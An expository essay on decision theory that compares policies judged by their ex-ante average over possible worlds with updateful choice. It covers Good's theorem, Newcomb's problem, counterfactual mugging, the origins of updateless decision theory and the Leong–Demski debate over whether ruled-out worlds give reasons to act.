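# Justifying a decision rule by its average over possible worlds, when some of those worlds are known not to be actual

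## What an average over possible worlds is, and when ruled-out worlds affect it

A common way to defend a rule for choosing under uncertainty is to show that it does best on average over all the ways things might turn out. A hospital adopts a screening test on these grounds, and an insurer sets its premiums the same way. The defence is harder to judge when the person choosing already knows that some of those possibilities did not come about, because part of the rule's good average may come from them. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and contributors to internet forums on rationality disagree about whether the average still gives her a reason to follow the rule, or whether she first needs some other reason to care about possibilities she knows did not come about. Most everyday choices are the same whichever side is right, and a small example shows why.

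### An umbrella and a forecast

A woman leaving for work can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and she will hear a weather forecast before she decides. A *possible world* is a complete way things might be. Only the forecast and whether it rains matter to her, so four worlds are enough. The table gives her *prior*, the probabilities she has before hearing the forecast, and what each act is worth to her. Carrying an umbrella loses her 2 points whatever the weather, and getting soaked loses her 10.

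| World | Prior | Take umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain, rain | 0.3 | −2 | −10 |
| Forecast of rain, dry | 0.1 | −2 | 0 |
| Forecast of dry weather, rain | 0.1 | −2 | −10 |
| Forecast of dry weather, dry | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |

A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to each body of evidence she might receive. Two forecasts and two acts make four policies. To score one of them, she multiplies its payoff in each world by the prior of that world and adds up the results. Always taking the umbrella scores −2. Never taking it scores −4. Taking it only after a forecast of rain scores −1.8, made up of −0.8 from the days with that forecast and −1 from the days when the forecaster wrongly promises dry weather. Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests scores −4.2. Following the forecast therefore has the best *ex-ante average*, the expected value of a policy by the prior.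 In general, let P(w) be the prior of world w, E(w) the evidence she receives in w, and u(a, w) the value of doing act a in w. The ex-ante average of policy p is then

$$V(p)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,u(p(E(w)),\,w).$$

Suppose she now hears a forecast of rain. The two worlds with a dry forecast become *ruled-out worlds*, meaning that they conflict with what she knows. She can drop them and calculate the *conditional expectation* of each act, which is its expected value under the probabilities updated on the evidence. The chance of rain is now 0.3/0.4, or 75%, so leaving the umbrella is worth −7.5 and taking it is worth −2, and she takes it. If the forecast had been dry, the chance of rain would have been one in six, leaving the umbrella would have been worth about −1.67, and she would have left it. By choosing the better act after each forecast, she follows the policy with the best average over all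 the worlds.

### Regrouping the sum

The match is no accident. One can add the terms of the sum in any order, so put together all the worlds in which the same evidence e arrives:

$$V(p)=\sum_{e}P(e)\sum_{w\in e}P(w\mid e)\,u(p(e),\,w).$$

The inner sum is the conditional expectation of the act the policy assigns to e. That act appears only in the group for e, so maximising each group separately maximises the total. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves the same result for minimising losses and stresses how much work it saves. With ten possible forecasts and two acts, for example, one can make ten choices between two acts instead of comparing 1,024 policies.

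Ahmed and Salow give an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government wants the highest total income and can set a separate tax regime for each American State. Everyone lives in exactly one State, so if the government picks the regime that is best for each State, the national total will be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime. Citizens correspond to worlds and States to bodies of evidence.

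The ruled-out worlds don't affect the choice between two policies that differ only in what the woman does after a forecast of rain. Taking the umbrella averages −0.8 + c and leaving it averages −3 + c, where c is the contribution of the worlds with the other forecast. Since c is the same in both, taking the umbrella is better by 2.2 whether or not she counts those worlds.

*Updateful choice* means choosing the act with the best conditional expectation. *Updateless choice* means choosing the act prescribed by the policy with the best ex-ante average. The second name comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, according to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*; the philosopher Christopher Meacham made a similar proposal in 2010. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues for choosing among policies on the grounds that a person who does so can always pick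 the policy that updating would have produced, while a person who updates first cannot always reproduce the best policy. This argument makes no difference in the umbrella case, because both ways of choosing lead to the same act there.

### Where the agreement breaks

The regrouping rests on assumptions that do not always hold, and the agreement can break in three ways.

A payoff in one world may depend on what the chooser would do in another. The Alignment Forum's page gives an example with a *predictor*, an agent who forecasts very reliably what the chooser does or would do. The predictor tosses a coin, shows her the result and asks whether she wants $10 or $20. The predictor also works out what she would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the coin shows heads. If her policy for tails is to ask for $20, then asking for $10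 now gets her nothing, and she would also have got nothing on tails. The tails world no longer adds a constant to both sides of the comparison, because its payoff varies with what she does on heads. In the formula, u must therefore take the whole policy as its input, not just one act. Yudkowsky draws the same boundary in *Updateless decision theories*, where he says that updateful choice suits cases in which the payoff depends only on one's behaviour given the evidence one actually received. The $20 answer also benefits her in the actual world, whereas in counterfactual mugging, where a stranger asks for money because a coin might have landed the other way, the act with the better average only loses her money in the actual world.

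A person's preferences may also not be separable across worlds, so that the value of a result in one world depends on what would have happened in others. Ahmed and Salow's government has such preferences if it dislikes inequality as well as wanting high incomes, since choosing the best regime for each State separately may leave the States with very unequal incomes. A mother also has such preferences if she tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat and still values the fairness of the toss after it has landed.

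People may instead judge the rule by an overall standard, such as an average error rate. Suppose the woman's employer accepts any umbrella rule that leaves her soaked on at most one day in eight. Following the forecast meets this standard, because she gets wet on one day in ten. But when the forecast is dry, her chance of a soaking is one in six, which is over the limit. The average is under the limit only because it includes days with a forecast of rain, when she carries the umbrella. If today's forecast is dry, she knows that today is not one of those days. Statisticians meet the same difficulty when a procedure's error rate includes readings that could only have come from an instrument nobody used.

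### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists also disagree about how an act bears on a payoff. Causal decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by what one expects it to cause. Anything the act cannot influence, such as a prediction already made, keeps the same probability whichever act one considers. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Its adherents calculate an act's expected value using probabilities conditional on the act, so a correlation between the act and an outcome counts even if the act does not cause the outcome.

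The standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that she would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. A causal decision theorist replies that the choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it holds.

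This dispute doesn't affect the umbrella sum. The sum gave each world a fixed probability whatever the woman did, which is harmless because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says the theories differ only in the kind of independence they require. An evidential theorist wants states of the world that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while a causal theorist wants states that are causally independent of them.

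Causal and evidential decision theory are updateful in their usual forms, but one can apply either to whole policies. The ex-ante average then has a causal and an evidential version. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) warns that the causal version can depend on which moment counts as "ex ante". In a Newcomb-like case that depends on the chooser's genes, a causal theorist who evaluates policies from a time after the chooser's birth still favours taking both boxes. From a time before the birth, the theorist could treat the genes as something the policy influences. So "the policy with the best average" can be an incomplete description unless it specifies the time of evaluation and the kind of dependence.

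### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof has two steps. First, a woman who must decide without the forecast has only two policies, always taking the umbrella and never taking it. Hearing the forecast adds two more, and the best of four policies cannot be worse than the best of two. Second, by the regrouping, if she hears the forecast and picks the act with the best conditional expectation, she carries out the best of the four. Her expected value rises from −2 to −1.8, so the forecast is worth 0.2 points to her. If no announcement could have changed her mind, the forecast would have been worth nothing. The guarantee that the forecast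 won't leave her worse off holds only in expectation. On one day in ten the forecaster predicts dry weather and she gets wet.

The conditions matter more than the proof. The information has to be free, and having it must not alter what the acts are worth. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography for the suspense, and who would be worse off for learning beforehand who the villain is. She must also update by the ordinary rules of probability and choose by expected value afterwards. Ahmed and Salow argue that preferences of the kind the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, which many people share and some theorists think reasonable, can make a free observation look harmful in advance. The theorem also fails to carry over to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single set of probabilities, as Bradley and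 Steele found in *Can free evidence be bad?*

The evidence must also sort the worlds into groups that do not overlap. In Ahmed and Salow's counterexample, a person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions, and she can read it only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. She is offered a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. After looking, she thinks "even" is two-thirds likely, so she buys that bet and loses. If the hand had pointed to an even number, she would have bought "odd" and also lost. If she had not looked, she would have bought neither. She receives the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand points to 53, but she averages over all three positions. Maximizing conditional expectation therefore differs from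 following the best policy here, because she can tell so little about her own evidence. The worlds she has ruled out still add only a constant.

A predictor can also make a decision theory recommend declining free information. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser may look into the opaque box before deciding, and the predictor has foreseen how she would respond to this offer. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, since by then the second box is just another $1,000. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist will decline to look. Pruss (2026), who uses Good's theorem to compare running an experiment with not running it, excludes such cases by assuming that the situation is "non-Newcombian". The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Nielsen with a 2024 proof that only causal decision theory respects the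 value of information, but causal decision theory cannot do so without restriction. In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has filled two boxes according to its prediction of whether the chooser would glance out of the window, and a causal decision theorist does better in expectation by not glancing.

### Two questions or one

Someone who fears what she might learn can sometimes avoid learning it, but once she has learned it, the best policy and the best act may differ for her. One proposal is that this is not a conflict, because updateless theories rank policies and updateful theories rank acts. Demski rejects this proposal in *Coherent Care*. He thinks a decision problem includes every situation in which the chooser might have to act, and that one should judge a way of deciding by its average performance over the whole problem. Updateless choice is best by that measure, though he concedes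 that it needs a prior from somewhere, while an updateful chooser can rely on her present beliefs.

The measure is again the ex-ante average, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that the average binds her now. Demski's other argument does not start from averages. He holds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. This is more promising, but it assumes that the woman still has the purpose she had before she saw the evidence, which is close to what is in dispute. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* describes the updateless course as following the policy one would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" what one now knows. He notes that the most immediate objection is that this means choosing lower payoffs even when one knows what they are.

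A person in that position can accept every figure in the sum, and even agree that she would have been glad to bind herself in advance, while still knowing that some of the worlds in the sum are not actual. If those worlds are to change what she does, someone has to explain what reason a ruled-out world gives her.

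## Paying a stranger because a coin might have landed the other way

On internet forums, the search for such a reason usually starts with a bet that nobody agreed to. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, a predictor who never lies. Omega tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. Had the coin landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Her decision whether to pay will change nothing else in the actual world.

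She has two policies to compare.

| Policy | Heads (prior ½) | Tails (prior ½) | Ex-ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Heads adds $5,000 to the average of the paying policy, and tails subtracts $50. The updateless choice, which uses this average over both worlds, is to pay. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, she can drop the heads world and compare the two acts by conditional expectation. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the updateful choice is to refuse. Unlike the worlds with the other forecast in the umbrella case, the heads world adds different amounts to the two policies, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

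The two answers can differ even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If it predicts her correctly with probability q, paying has the better average whenever (2q − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, that is, when q is above 50.5%.

Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons to pay. If the woman had known about the game beforehand, she could have given herself such a reason by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused Omega. But she hears of the game only after the toss, and she will never meet Omega again, so she can't expect to profit from a later round. Nesov also stipulates that if reality has many branches, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. He asks whether giving up the money counts as "winning", the forum members' word for what rational people ought to do. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov thought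 one could read the maxim that rationalists should win as advice to refuse. Yudkowsky argued that most people say yes once they imagine Omega as a regular part of their surroundings.

### Regret, and a friend with a lottery ticket

Some of the first replies to Nesov's post appealed to regret. Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega had told the agent that it would have given her $10,000 if it had not predicted that she would refuse to pay. She would certainly wish she were the sort of person who pays. One commenter argued that she should therefore be that sort of person when the coin lands tails.

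Another commenter swapped the amounts. Omega now offers $100 on heads to anyone who would hand over $10,000 on tails. If the coin lands heads, a refuser will again wish she were someone who pays, since she would be $100 richer. But the paying policy now averages −$4,950, and nobody would adopt it in advance. Her regret after one result is therefore a poor guide to choosing a policy. To use regret as an argument, she has to weigh her regret on heads against her regret on tails, which means averaging over both results again.

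The same discussion includes a more familiar case. A company is selling 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, with a single prize of $10,000. Only two tickets remain when its van reaches the woman's house. She is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some commenters thought she owed it to him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that she wants to maintain her friendship with Bob and would like him to do such favours again. Those are reasons to pay in the actual world. The example makes paying feel natural, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lost bet, whereas Nesov designed his case to remove every other reason to pay.

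### Where updateless decision theory came from

Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley, thought of a case like this before Nesov did, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny to a beggar. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and then to stick to the plan. Under this rule, the traveller gives the penny. Easwaran found this behaviour odd, but he agreed that it looked like the best plan for someone who didn't yet know whom he would meet.

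Eliezer Yudkowsky was sure that one should pay but could not derive it. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he raises the stakes to $1,000 and $1,000,000 and says that paying is the only consistent answer for someone who expects to meet many problems of this kind. His theory dealt with Newcomb's problem but did not cover this case. The chooser already knows how the coin landed when Omega asks her to pay. Yudkowsky wanted her to decide as if she did not know, but he had no formal account of how her decision in one state of knowledge should depend on the decision she would make in another.

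Wei Dai supplied one about three weeks later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the chooser as a procedure that takes all her memories and observations as input and returns her decision as output. He treats each way the world might be as a program. Some of these programs run her procedure, and others contain something that depends on it, such as a predictor who works out what it would return. For each possible output, the chooser considers how all the programs would run if she returned it for her present input. She then picks the output with the best expected value across all the programs.

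Dai's version of the mugging swaps heads and tails, but works the same way with Nesov's coin. The woman receives the input "tails, and Omega asks for $100". In the tails program, returning "pay" costs her $100. In the heads program she never receives that input, but Omega works out what she would return if she did, and pays her only if it is "pay". The heads program therefore depends on her answer and stays in the sum. Dai starts her with $100, so paying averages $5,050 and refusing $100, a difference of $4,950, as before.

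She never reduces the weight of the heads program to zero. Dai explains that she may ignore any program that never gives her this input and doesn't depend on her output, because such a program only contributes a constant, as in the umbrella case, and cannot affect the comparison. A chooser of this kind can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and she has to state the probability that the next ball drawn is red. The policy with the best average score is to say one half at first and four ninths after one red ball, as someone who updated in the usual way would.

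In the simplest form of updateless choice, which McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the chooser does all the calculation before any input arrives. She finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then only looks up the entry for the input she receives. Dai's first post on the idea didn't use the name "updateless", according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

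Dai's construction gave Yudkowsky the general procedure he had asked for, but it does not give a sceptic a reason to pay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) assumes that the woman's decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, and that the two have equal weight. Because the theory is updateless, learning that she is in the tails universe does not change those weights. The construction does not explain why heads should keep a weight of one half after the coin has landed tails.

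### The charge of circularity

In 2019 Chris Leong, another contributor to LessWrong, asked for that missing reason. He leaned towards paying and disputed only the justifications people gave for it. A woman who has learned that the coin landed tails knows that she won't receive $10,000 whatever she does. Leong accepts that if it had landed heads, being someone who would refuse to pay would have cost her the money. But he thinks she can agree with this and still say it is irrelevant to her now, so repeating it doesn't answer her objection.

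The usual reply is that she would have committed herself to paying if she had known about the game. But she didn't know and made no commitment, and Leong asks why she should act as though she had made one. He contrasts her position with Newcomb's problem. A person facing the two boxes would like to have been committed to taking only the opaque one, and if she acts as though she was, she will find that she was. After tails, the woman would like not to have been committed to paying, and if she refuses, she will find that she wasn't.

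He also considers paying as a hedge. If she thinks there is even a one in fifty chance that she ought to count the heads world, she should pay. That figure is almost exactly the break-even point, since a fiftieth of $4,950 is $99 and forty-nine fiftieths of $100 is $98. Leong accepts this as advice for someone who really meets Omega, but it doesn't answer his question, which is whether the heads world ought to count.

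Demski defended paying, and he and Leong argued about it at length. When Demski said that reasoning which counts both outcomes does better on average, Leong answered that the average includes worlds the woman knows she is not in. Leong said this made the argument circular. It tries to show that she should take ruled-out worlds into account by pointing out that people who do so do better on average. But the average already includes those worlds, so she needs an independent reason to care about them before she has any reason to care about the average.

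Commenters on Nesov's post had come close to this objection ten years earlier. MBlume proposed the rule of taking any action one's past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and one's present preferences. MBlume then noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would not have committed to anything. Another commenter asked which state of information the woman should judge the bet from, and suggested that the most natural choice is the one she is actually in.

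Leong has shown that the argument lacks a premise, so calling it "circular" is a little too strong. The paying policy averages $4,950 whether or not the heads world matters to her, but that average doesn't determine how much weight she should give heads now that she knows the coin landed tails. If she gives heads a weight of h and tails a weight of 1 − h, paying is better whenever 10,000h is greater than 100(1 − h), or when h is more than about 1%. The size of the prize makes the answer easy for anyone who gives heads any serious weight, but anyone who gives it zero weight should refuse, however large the prize.

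### The same charge in the other direction

Demski replied that Leong was the one begging the question. Leong's only objection to counting the heads world is that the woman knows it did not happen. Treating that as a reason to exclude it already assumes an updateful point of view.

This is fair as a point about the arithmetic. The figure of −$100 is also a weighted sum, with a weight of zero on heads, and the refuser cannot derive that weight, or a weight of one half, from the sum itself. She also cannot use the regrouping argument, because here maximizing conditional expectation leads to the policy with the worse ex-ante average. She therefore needs a separate premise, perhaps that an act can only be good or bad because of what happens in worlds that may still be actual. That is a claim about what reasons are, and no calculation establishes it, though many people find it obvious.

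Leong conceded much of this, admitting that he had not argued from first principles for looking only at the tails world. He had made it the default because he thought an ordinary person would start there, and he wanted an argument strong enough to persuade that person. Someone who already reasons updatelessly doesn't need such an argument. Demski agreed that updateful reasoning is a natural place to start, especially for people trained in economics or Bayesian statistics.

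That agreement settles who has to persuade whom, and Leong's choice of default seems reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the default is correct. Someone already convinced that she should pay learns from the charge of circularity only that she can't persuade a refuser by citing the $4,950.

### Thinking about the decision in advance

Demski's main argument tries to avoid the circle. Someone working out how to make decisions is mostly thinking about decisions she hasn't faced yet. She doesn't know whether she will ever meet Omega, or how the coin will land if she does. The average of $4,950 is therefore her expected value given everything she knows, and it includes no worlds she has ruled out. An updateful chooser can accept every step of this argument, and she will conclude that she ought to behave updatelessly if Omega comes.

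Demski thinks the description of the problem supports him. If we consider tails alone, with no possibility of heads, a stranger is asking for $100 out of the blue, and everyone agrees that the person asked may refuse. The case is interesting only because the coin could have landed heads, so Demski judges a way of dealing with it by its results over both outcomes, as he does in *Coherent Care*.

He also explains why he thinks this test is better than its rivals. If an evidential decision theorist plans for future situations by grading each act on its evidential expected value in the situation where she performs it, she will decide to remain an evidential decision theorist. A causal decision theorist who grades acts by causal expected value will also remain one. Every way of deciding passes a test that uses its own standard, so passing is no evidence in its favor. Demski says that if either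 of them instead asks which way of deciding has the highest expected value by her present estimate, she will arrive at updateless decision theory.

This is Demski's strongest answer to the charge of circularity, because someone who gives no weight to ruled-out worlds can still accept its starting point. But it proves only that a person should want, before the coin lands, to be someone who pays. Leong never denied that, and he has no objection to committing to pay in future muggings. He asks what a woman should do if she has made no commitment and first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. When Demski says that the role of decision theory is to guide future actions, Leong accuses him of trying to win by definition. Leong also points out that the story only requires that heads could have happened, which leaves open whether that possibility bears on what she should do.

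Demski says that if people did decision theory mainly to help with the decision in front of them, his argument would make no sense and Leong's would. But people could presumably use it both to think ahead and to make the decision in front of them. The woman with the umbrella used it after she had heard the forecast. A reader who thinks about Omega at home is thinking ahead, as Demski says, but the woman who is looking at Omega is not. To apply the reader's conclusion to her, he needs the further premise that a verdict reached in advance keeps its authority after she has learned the outcome. For a woman who never thought about the matter, he needs the stronger premise that a verdict she *would* have reached has that authority.

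*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* states such a premise openly. It proposes that the reason to pay is something like cooperation with one's past self, and that this reason is separate from decision theory. Many people feel bound by what they used to want. The proposal is less help to someone whose past self had no view about Omega, because she has no earlier wish to cooperate with.

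### Advice that a person later rejects

Demski has another argument for giving earlier verdicts this authority. He counts it against a decision theory if its followers would want to commit to an act in advance but would choose differently when the time came. Causal and evidential decision theorists both do this. As the LessWrong wiki's entry on updateless decision theory notes, they refuse Omega when it asks, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

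He compares this with a trip to the grocery store. A woman may reasonably set out for the store and turn back when she learns that it is closed. But it would be strange for her to think beforehand that she should go even if it is closed, and then turn back on learning that it is. She has already considered that possibility, so the news gives her no reason to change her mind about what to do. In the same way, a causal decision theorist thinks beforehand that she should pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses on learning that it did.

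The comparison shows that something has changed that her plan already allowed for, but it doesn't show which of her two opinions is mistaken. Going to a closed store was never worth anything, so the fault in that story lies in the plan. Planning to pay on tails is worth a great deal, but all of its value comes from heads, and she reverses her opinion when she learns the coin landed tails. A refuser can say we should expect this reversal when a plan is good because of one outcome and she has to carry it out in the other. Consistency alone doesn't favour paying either, since a woman who planned to refuse and then refused would also be consistent, although her plan would have the lower average.

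Yudkowsky's comment on Nesov's post argues for consistency more bluntly. He said that any agent who would refuse to pay Omega, but could rewrite its own way of deciding, would rewrite it so as to pay. He therefore saw little point in studying theories that their own followers would abandon. *Understanding Trust*, Demski's later formal work on the same general idea, examines which properties of agents persist over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. When Leong's discussion turned to which theory is *right*, Demski answered that highly capable agents would pay, because they would have changed themselves if necessary, and that he could not say what else "the right decision theory" might refer to.

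Philosophers disagree about whether a wish to bind oneself counts against the rule one follows. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that it need not. They described people who follow standard decision theory into a disastrous series of choices, which they would have avoided if they had been able to bind themselves. They concluded that this does not count against the theory, since the trouble arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

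Schwarz gives a reason for keeping the two things apart. He says it is uncontroversial that in Newcomb's problem, a person who can commit herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But this turns her future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without weighing up what she knows and wants. We therefore can't infer from the commitment's success how a person who is still free to decide should do it, and the woman in front of Omega is still free. Demski would say that a good way of deciding makes commitment unnecessary, because a person who follows it does without compulsion what she would have bound herself to do. This ideal is attractive, but it assumes that the later decision should be judged from the earlier viewpoint, which a refuser doubts.

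Leong himself agrees that the clash counts against updateful choice, but he denies that it is conclusive. He says it might persuade someone to part with $100, but perhaps not to let herself be tortured. He asks Demski to imagine that Omega wants to cut off someone's hand, and would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads. This may be proportionally as good a bargain as the original, but people will still be very tempted to keep the hand. The higher stakes don't change the logic, but they do suggest that some people who would cheerfully pay $100 are not committed to the principle behind it.

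### Refusing a few times while one learns

Demski's remaining reply is about learning. He says no agent is perfect from the start, so we should expect one to make some mistakes before it settles on a good policy. If an agent refuses Omega a few times and pays from then on, an observer can't call the early refusals rational or irrational, because that depends on the prior it began with. But it shouldn't keep refusing forever. He adds that an agent in a truly isolated case, with no experience of anything similar, has not yet learned how to reason about it and might reasonably do anything.

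Leong answered that this sounded very much like permission to refuse, since he was asking about a person who meets Omega once. He seems to be right. Repetition also removes the dispute. Suppose Omega tosses a coin for the same woman ten times. If she always pays, a single heads more than covers all her payments, and she ends up poorer only if all ten tosses land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. She collects her winnings in the actual world, so an updateful chooser who expects enough further rounds will pay. This is presumably why Nesov specified that the deal was unique.

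Demski doubts that we understand what it means for someone to face a decision problem unless we can say how she came to believe she was in it, and he thinks a learner handles a new case by generalising from similar ones. Leong replied that a person can find out about a problem in other ways, such as watching others face it or hearing of it from someone trustworthy. She would then know all she needs to know about Omega without having met it before. Leong is willing to study repeated cases to understand learning, but he doesn't accept that every problem is really a repeated one.

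### Which prior, and as of when

A mugging that is already under way also raises a difficulty for people who are happy to count ruled-out worlds, because they have to say how far back in time to set the prior. Demski admits that even updateless decision theory leaves a subjective question about how much information belongs in the prior. An updateless chooser will refuse to pay if her prior already includes the news that the coin landed tails. So which muggers she pays depends on what she, or whoever made her, knew when she became updateless.

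*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes one form of this. A person with an updateful theory can resolve, at the earliest opportunity, always to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting, had she known about the problem when she made the resolution. The resolution therefore requires only what her old theory would have endorsed committing to at that time. If she makes it the day before the toss, she should pay. If she first makes it after Omega has told her that the coin landed tails, it does not require her to pay, because by then she had nothing to gain from committing to do so.

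Leong sees that this covers more cases than it first appears to. Even if Omega set up its game before the woman was born, she may have had time to resolve to pay in all such games before she learned how hers turned out. But if her resolution came too late to influence Omega's prediction, a causal decision theorist would see no benefit in it, though an evidential decision theorist could welcome it as evidence that Omega had predicted she would pay. The argument also doesn't cover the case that interests Leong, in which she made no earlier resolution.

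Dai has not settled the matter either. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), he considers several answers to an old question of his about selfish values. One is to freeze those values, which he says we could interpret as becoming updateless with respect to one's prior at the time. A woman who froze her values and her prior after hearing how the coin landed would keep her $100. The other options he considers are going back to earlier values and keeping a decision theory that looks irrational.

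The choice of prior can change the answer in another way. Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, invented No-mega, a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose a woman opens a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying earns her an average of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing earns her an average of $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p exceeds about 33%. Before she opens the box, she may have no good reason to think one predictor is more likely than the other.

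A payer who dismisses No-mega once Omega is standing in front of her, as one commenter suggested, is updating. She has used the evidence that Omega came to dismiss the worlds in which only No-mega comes, and a refuser will ask why she may not use the evidence that the coin landed tails to dismiss heads. Another commenter suggested that a payer should, from the beginning, give more weight to worlds in which she meets Omega than to worlds in which she meets Omega while No-mega watches. That may be a sensible prior, but it doesn't address Caspian's box, in which only one of them appears. A payer needs either a principle that lets her ignore No-mega and still count heads or a prior on which No-mega is unlikely, and she can't get either from the $4,950 figure.

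Demski still believes that the woman should pay, but he says that much of his argument fails for agents with limited reasoning ability who are part of the world they reason about, and that this has made him pessimistic about updateless ideas. He also thinks it sensible to refuse some muggings in which Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin.

Leong does too, though he had been an updateful reasoner until shortly before the exchange. He changed his mind because of a two-sided version of the game, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and a payer comes out ahead either way. Other defenders of paying have looked for the independent reason in the woman's situation or values. She might suspect that she is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, or she might care about what would have happened to her on heads.

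## Reasons to care about the other outcome: simulation, many worlds and preference

Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating the woman in enough detail that the simulated woman has the same experiences as the real one. If the coin lands heads, Omega starts the simulation, tells the simulated woman that the coin landed tails, and sees whether she pays. If she does, the real woman gets $10,000. A woman who hears "tails" from Omega therefore can't be sure that the coin landed tails. She may be the real woman in a world where it did, or the simulated woman in a world where it landed heads.

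The heads world is therefore no longer ruled out, and updateful choice favours paying. Each world contains one woman who hears "tails", so suppose she gives probability one half to being simulated and one half to being real. If she is simulated, paying earns the real woman $10,000. If she is real, it costs her $100. The conditional expectation of paying is $4,950, the same as the ex-ante average. Even a causal decision theorist can pay, since the simulated woman's payment causes Omega to hand over the money. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes a similar calculation for Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist who gives probability one half to being the predictor's simulation expects to gain $499,500 by taking only the opaque box.

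### Which woman she might be

This kind of uncertainty is *self-locating*. It concerns who or where one is, and it can remain even when one knows everything about the world. Under a popular principle of indifference, a person should divide her confidence equally among all the people in a world whose evidence matches hers. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sceptical threat to this principle. If the universe contains enough Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived observers assembled by random fluctuations with false memories, the principle implies that one is almost certainly such a brain. The paper considers replacing indifference with some degree of bias, but finds that this leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances. The woman should pay whenever the probability that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 101,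 so only a strong bias towards thinking herself real would stop her from paying.

An even split between the two worlds is less obvious if Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin. A simulated woman then hears "tails" however the coin lands, and on tails the real woman hears it as well. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to assign in such cases. A "halfer" keeps the probability of heads at one half and divides the other half between the two women on tails. A "thirder" gives each of the three women a third. Both will pay if the prize is $10,000. If the prize is only $60, the halfer still expects to gain $5 by paying (half of $60 minus a quarter of $100), even though the policy of paying loses $20 on average. The thirder refuses, which is also the better policy by the ex-ante average. *Can CDT rationalise* cites a proof by Piccione and Rubinstein that, when all the dependence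 is through exact copies, the policy with the best average is always compatible with causal decision theory and a generalised form of thirding.

Compatibility is a weak guarantee, because a worse policy may also be compatible. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and awards $100 if both simulated women pay, but asks for $101 on tails. The policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. A thirder who expects the other women to pay thinks she has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation, so she values paying at two-thirds of $100 minus a third of $101, or $33. If she expects them to refuse, she gains nothing by paying alone, so she refuses. Both policies are therefore stable, even though refusing has the better average.

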